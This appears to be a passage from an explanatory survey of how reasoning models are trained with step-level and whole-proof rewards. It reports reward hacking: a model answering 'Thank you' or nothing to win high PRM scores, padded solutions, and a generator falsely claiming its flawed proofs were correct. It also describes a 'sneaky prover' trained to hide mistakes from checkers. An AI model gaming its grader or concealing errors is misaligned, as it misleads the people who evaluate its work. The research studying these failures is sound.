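Adding the scores instead rewards extra steps. If every acceptable step earns 0.9, ten steps earn 9 points, and ten restatements of the problem earn another 9. Adding the logarithms of the scores penalises extra steps, as multiplying the scores does, because the logarithm of a number between 0 and 1 is negative. The same PRM can therefore encourage padding or terseness, depending on how its scores are combined.

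Choosing acceptable steps one at a time can cause padding even without training. This is probably why so many solutions stalled in the first phase of PRM800K, since the procedure favoured acceptable steps whether or not they helped finish the solution. The candidate steps were often repetitive, and labelers spent much of their time on long, uninteresting solutions.

### Training on summed rewards

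In reinforcement learning, the credit for a step is normally its own reward plus all later rewards. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of training a model on step rewards summed this way. They built a process reward model (PRM) from PRM800K and used it to train Qwen models on competition problems.

One example solution has nine steps. The first three only introduce or plan the solution, and the PRM scored them 0.97, 0.75 and 0.99. The other six carry it out, and scored 0.90, −0.53, 0.70, −0.70, −0.22 and −0.32. Each step's total credit is its own score plus the scores of all later steps, so the first step gets 2.54 and the fifth gets −1.07. Training on these totals makes the model more likely to plan and less likely to solve, although a plan is only useful if the model carries it out.

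The models learned to plan without solving. Training collapsed after 25 updates, and after 80 updates the average score on five sets of problems had fallen from 39.5% before training to about 30%.

Cheng and colleagues then based the credit on the worst step. If step w has the lowest score, the rule is:

credit for step t = the lowest score from step t onwards, if t ≤ w

credit for step t = 0, if t > w

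In the example, step 7 is the worst, so steps 1 to 7 each get −0.70 and steps 8 and 9 get 0. Planning steps no longer get positive credit when the solution fails. The researchers used a smoothed version of this rule. In the example, it gives all nine steps negative credit, and the first wrong step gets the lowest value.

With this rule, a 7-billion-parameter model stayed stable for over 200 updates and reached an average of 49.3%. Rewarding only right answers gave 48.3% and took about three times as many updates to reach the same accuracy. The best result, 53.3%, came from combining the PRM with known answers for a tenth of the problems. Almost all of that lead came from one collection, AMC23, where the score rose from 60% to 82.5%. On the other four, the combined method averaged about 46%, compared with about 45% for either reward alone.

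These figures cover only final answers. Scoring a solution by its lowest step score also doesn't generally reward a model for filling gaps. Adding the missing reason to step 3 of the odd-number proof can raise the solution's score only if the PRM had marked step 3 down for omitting it. Otherwise, the extra sentence can only leave the score unchanged or lower it.

### What models learn when the PRM is the only judge

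The new rule delayed reward hacking but didn't prevent it. After 270 updates, the PRM-only model's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell sharply. It had learned to reply with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The PRM scored each step without access to later ones, and it gave these replies high scores. This happened in every run that relied on the PRM alone. Providing known answers for a tenth of the problems was enough to stop the reward hacking, since an empty reply is never correct.

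The reward formula can also change how a model divides its work. Reinforcement learning compares each reward with a baseline, and one baseline that Cheng and colleagues tried penalised solutions with more steps. The model eventually put its whole solution into one step. A PRM can't locate an error there, because it gives the whole text a single score.

Checking final answers against known ones doesn't prevent every failure either. When the researchers doubled the weight of the PRM's rewards, the model began to write long, repetitive solutions that still ended in the right answer. Training collapsed within five updates after these solutions first appeared. The answer checker couldn't detect the repetition, and the PRM's training data contained nothing like it.

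The problem is easier to see in training on formal proofs, where Lean can be used to check whether a grader is wrong. *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* (2026) describes training a prover partly on another model's predictions of whether Lean would accept a proof, to save time. By update 250, two weaker predictors were accepting 74.1% and 99.6% of invalid proofs.

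Step rewards can work well when the grader is reliable. In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026), Lean supplied a reward for each tactic and for the whole proof. Using both worked better than using either alone, and the average proof length stayed about the same. This suggests that the failures above come mainly from combining the scores badly and from trusting a PRM that makes mistakes, not from rewarding steps.

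### Why DeepSeek decided against PRMs

In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model it trained on mathematics mainly with rewards for right answers. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), Daya Guo, Dejian Yang and colleagues explain why they abandoned process reward models (PRMs). They found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to determine whether one was correct. Automatic labels could be unsatisfactory, and human labeling was too slow to scale up. They also thought a model trained against a PRM would inevitably learn to exploit it, and that retraining the PRM to prevent this would take more computing power and complicate training.

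They accept that PRMs are good at choosing among finished solutions and guiding a search, but say that in large-scale training the benefits were small compared with the extra computing. They give no figures, and add that their failure doesn't prove the approach can't work. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues support the prediction about exploitation, but also suggest that a modest supply of known answers can delay it.

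For tasks without a reliable reward, the R1 team used human-written examples and limited reinforcement learning to a few hundred updates. Writing proofs is one such task, and later the same year another DeepSeek team went back to training with an AI grader.

### Rewarding proofs and honest self-assessment

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, avoided having to define a step by grading whole proofs. Their method has four stages.

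1. Mathematical experts scored AI-written proofs of competition problems. A proof got 1 if it was complete, with every step clearly justified. It got 0.5 if it was sound overall but omitted some details or had minor errors, and 0 if it had a fatal error or a severe omission.
2. The researchers trained a verifier to describe a proof's faults and predict its score. The reward was 1 minus the difference between its score and the experts'.
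3. They added a second check on the faults themselves. With the original reward, a verifier could earn full marks for predicting 0.5 even if it had invented the fault. Experts therefore graded the verifier's criticisms, and the researchers trained another model to do the same. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by that model's grade.
4. They trained a proof generator, the reasoning model, to write a proof followed by an assessment of it. The verifier graded both.

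The second checker's average grade for the verifier's criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's own scores stayed equally accurate. Those grades were also part of the training reward, so the rise is weaker evidence of improvement than new grading by experts would be.

The generator had to assess itself because it tended to claim success when asked to review its own proof, even if the verifier could easily find flaws. If the output has the right format, its reward is:

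reward = 0.76 × (proof score) + 0.24 × (accuracy of its own score) × (quality of its criticisms)

The accuracy is again 1 minus the difference between the two scores. The table shows what the generator earns if its criticisms are otherwise perfect.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator gives the same score | Generator claims a perfect proof |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | At most 0.50 |
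| 0 | 0.24 | 0 |

Admitting a fault always scores higher than hiding it, and fixing it scores higher still. Suppose the generator writes the odd-number proof and the verifier treats the missing reason in step 3 as an omitted detail. Admitting the omission scores 0.62, but adding a sentence stating that k(k + 1) is even scores 1.00. The formula has no penalty for length, so a model should learn to include any detail that the verifier might miss. This follows from the formula, but Shao and colleagues did not measure it.

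The same rubric gives a proof 0.5 for either an omitted detail or a minor error. If the verifier treats the argument from 4 and 2 as a minor error, a generator that can't show why step 3 is true gets the same proof score for guessing a reason as for omitting one. It may score higher by guessing if the verifier misses the error.

In other respects the rubric is stricter than mathematical practice. A generator may not rely on a result from a published paper unless it also proves that result. Thurston's colleagues routinely quoted known facts without proof, and many of their papers would presumably have lost marks under this rule.

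As the generator improved, its errors became harder for people to find, and the researchers automated the labeling. The verifier analysed each new proof many times, and the second checker confirmed or rejected the faults it reported. Each proof's label was the lowest score that enough confirmed analyses supported, or 1 if the checker confirmed no faults. This process completely replaced human labeling in the last two rounds, and the researchers report that its labels agreed well with expert judgment. But taking the lowest supported score could gradually make the standard stricter, because each additional analysis is another chance for the verifier to report a small omission as a fault.

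In 2025 the resulting model solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Experts graded these proofs, so the results are much stronger evidence of correct reasoning than matching final answers would be. But they don't show how much of the success came from training, because for the hardest problems the model started with 64 proofs, analysed each 64 times, and revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds.

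### Partial credit for steps that lack a reason

*QED-Nano* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) used a finer scale to train a much smaller model, with 4 billion parameters. Gemini 3 Pro wrote a separate 7-point marking scheme for each of about 5,000 olympiad problems, and the smaller GPT-OSS-20B applied the schemes during training. One scheme gives 1 point for an inequality, 4 for proving that a sequence is bounded and 2 for proving that it eventually repeats.

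Under the grader's instructions, an intermediate claim gets credit only if the proof justifies it, and a plausible but under-justified step gets "conservative partial credit". A missing reason therefore loses some of the points for one part of the proof. If that part is worth 1 point, the loss is at most a seventh of the total, whereas an omitted detail halves the proof score in DeepSeekMath-V2. The smaller penalty gives the model less incentive to fill small gaps, but an incomplete attempt at a hard problem can still score higher than a worthless one.

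Before this training, the model learned to imitate 7,500 proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2. The table shows its scores after each stage on two sets of proof problems and one set of final-answer problems. Gemini 3 Pro graded the proofs.

| Stage | IMO-ProofBench | ProofBench | IMO-AnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 20.4% | 19.5% | 55.8% |
| After imitation | 39.5% | 33.3% | 57.5% |
| After training on grades | 40.0% | 44.9% | 67.5% |

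On IMO-ProofBench, nearly all the improvement came from imitation. Training on grades helped much more on ProofBench, perhaps partly because the marking schemes and grading prompt came from the same research as that test. But training on grades also raised the score on IMO-AnswerBench by 10 points, even though the model had no training on answer-only questions, so the model probably became better at solving problems too.

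A member of the team with experience of judging AI proofs read a sample of the proofs. The original model's often had obvious flaws, such as circular reasoning and unjustified simplifications, while the final model's were well structured, explicit and easy to follow. The same person also read proofs by Nomos-1, another open model, whose concise style could be elegant but made mistakes harder to detect. These are one person's impressions, and they don't cover the model when it had only been trained to imitate DeepSeekMath-V2's proofs, so the clearer style may come from that imitation and not from the grades.

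The evaluator found no clear sign that the model was exploiting the AI grader. The evaluator and the grader disagreed most about an olympiad solution that relied on heavy computation. The grader gave it a much higher score than the evaluator, who found an algebraic error and too many gaps.

### Writing for a weaker reader

Another way to get more explicit solutions is to reward a model for convincing a less capable reader. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues tried this at OpenAI with primary-school problems (*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, 2024).

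The researchers first trained a model only to get right answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions became longer, solved each problem in several ways, and eventually became almost unintelligible. They then gave people 45 seconds per solution to decide whether it was correct. As training went on, people became slower and less accurate, especially on problems that the model couldn't solve reliably.

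The researchers then set up a game between this model, the prover, and a verifier whose original training had used about a thousandth as much computing. They rewarded the prover for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions when they had asked it to be helpful and with incorrect ones when they had asked it to be sneaky. In each round, they trained a new verifier on solutions from earlier rounds, so it learned to recognise more of the sneaky prover's tricks.

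By the end of training, people could judge the helpful prover's solutions as well as they could before any training. Its accuracy had improved substantially but was still lower than that of the model trained only on answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this difference a legibility tax. Lightman and colleagues had reported the opposite, a negative alignment tax, but they measured how well a reward model selected among solutions, not the effect of training the model that wrote them.

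Nobody graded individual steps in this game, and the verifier learned only from final answers. The pressure to write clearly came from having to convince a weak verifier. But convincing the verifier isn't enough by itself. When the researchers rewarded a prover only for high verifier scores, its accuracy fell below 20% against some early verifiers.

The verifier's ability also mattered. A verifier as large as the prover led to accurate solutions that people found hard to check, and one with a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute made training unstable. The researchers say poorly chosen training settings could also explain these results. If the effect is real, choosing a verifier is a little like choosing the intended reader of a proof, because a weaker reader needs more explanation but may not be able to follow the argument.

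A solution can be easy to check without being fully justified. A person with 45 seconds to check a short solution to a simple problem may accept it without noticing that it omits a reason. The sneaky prover also got better at hiding mistakes, and in a small pilot study, people became worse at spotting them.

### Would stricter grading lead to better proofs?

No published experiment appears to have trained the same model under lenient and strict rules for gaps in proofs, with nothing else changed, and compared the proofs' length, omissions and correctness. Qu and colleagues mention stricter rewards only as possible future work. The likely effects have to be inferred from how the training methods work.

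Lowering every mark by the same amount may not change what a model learns. DeepSeekMath-V2 and QED-Nano were both trained by comparing each attempt's score with the average for several attempts at the same problem. Suppose four proofs get 7, 5, 3 and 1 points. The average is 4, so their advantages, or differences from the average, are +3, +1, −1 and −3. If a stricter grader takes a point off each, the average falls to 3 and the advantages stay the same. Because uniform differences don't affect this kind of training, Qu and colleagues ignored them when choosing their grader.

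A stricter grading rule affects what a model learns when it lowers the scores of some attempts more than others. Suppose a model writes 16 versions of the odd-number proof, and half of them omit the reason that k(k + 1) is even. If the grader passes all 16, the model learns nothing from comparing them. If the grader fails the 8 that omit the reason, training makes the complete version more likely. If all 16 omit it, the strict grader fails them all, and the model again learns nothing from the comparison.

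With pass-or-fail grades, strict rules can stop a model from learning on hard problems. If each attempt has a 20% chance of passing, all 16 attempts at a problem fail about 3% of the time. If a stricter rule reduces that chance to 2%, all 16 fail 72% of the time. Partial credit helps because attempts that would all fail can still get different marks.

The closest measured evidence comes from changing how an already trained model solves problems. Qu and colleagues tested DeepSeekMath-V2's procedure of repeated checking and revision, which tells a model to write rigorous proofs and reject weak ones. It raised QED-Nano's score on IMO-ProofBench from 40% to 54%, using about 17 times as much text. But on IMO-AnswerBench, accuracy fell from 66.3% to 58.3%. The researchers explain that solutions that skip details or make reasonable simplifying assumptions often reach the right answer. The procedure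 replaced some of these with solutions that looked more rigorous but were less accurate. The same procedure raised GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 61.5% to 69.8%, so demanding rigor doesn't always reduce accuracy.

*The Memory Trap* (2026) changed how strict AI graders were, but didn't train a reasoning model on their grades. The graders kept notes from earlier sessions, and notes about rigor made all five models give lower grades to 462 strong proofs. If strong proofs lose more marks than flawed ones, training a model on those grades will do less to make it favor strong proofs.

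The length of a model's output isn't a reliable sign of how thoroughly the model justifies its claims. When Qu and colleagues trained the original 4-billion-parameter model on grades, its output became longer. But the version that had first imitated DeepSeekMath-V2 was already writing hundreds of thousands of tokens, often repeating itself, and the same training made its output shorter. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), a study of reasoning about sound, responses shrank almost to nothing when training rewarded only the outcome, and grew without limit when the researchers used a grading rubric but removed the penalty for length.

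A proper test would train copies of one model on the same problems, with graders that differ only in which gaps they accept. People who didn't know which copy wrote which proof would then count the false steps and missing reasons in each proof. They would also have to check whether the added reasons were valid, because a model could learn from a strict grader to give a reason for every step without learning to give valid ones.
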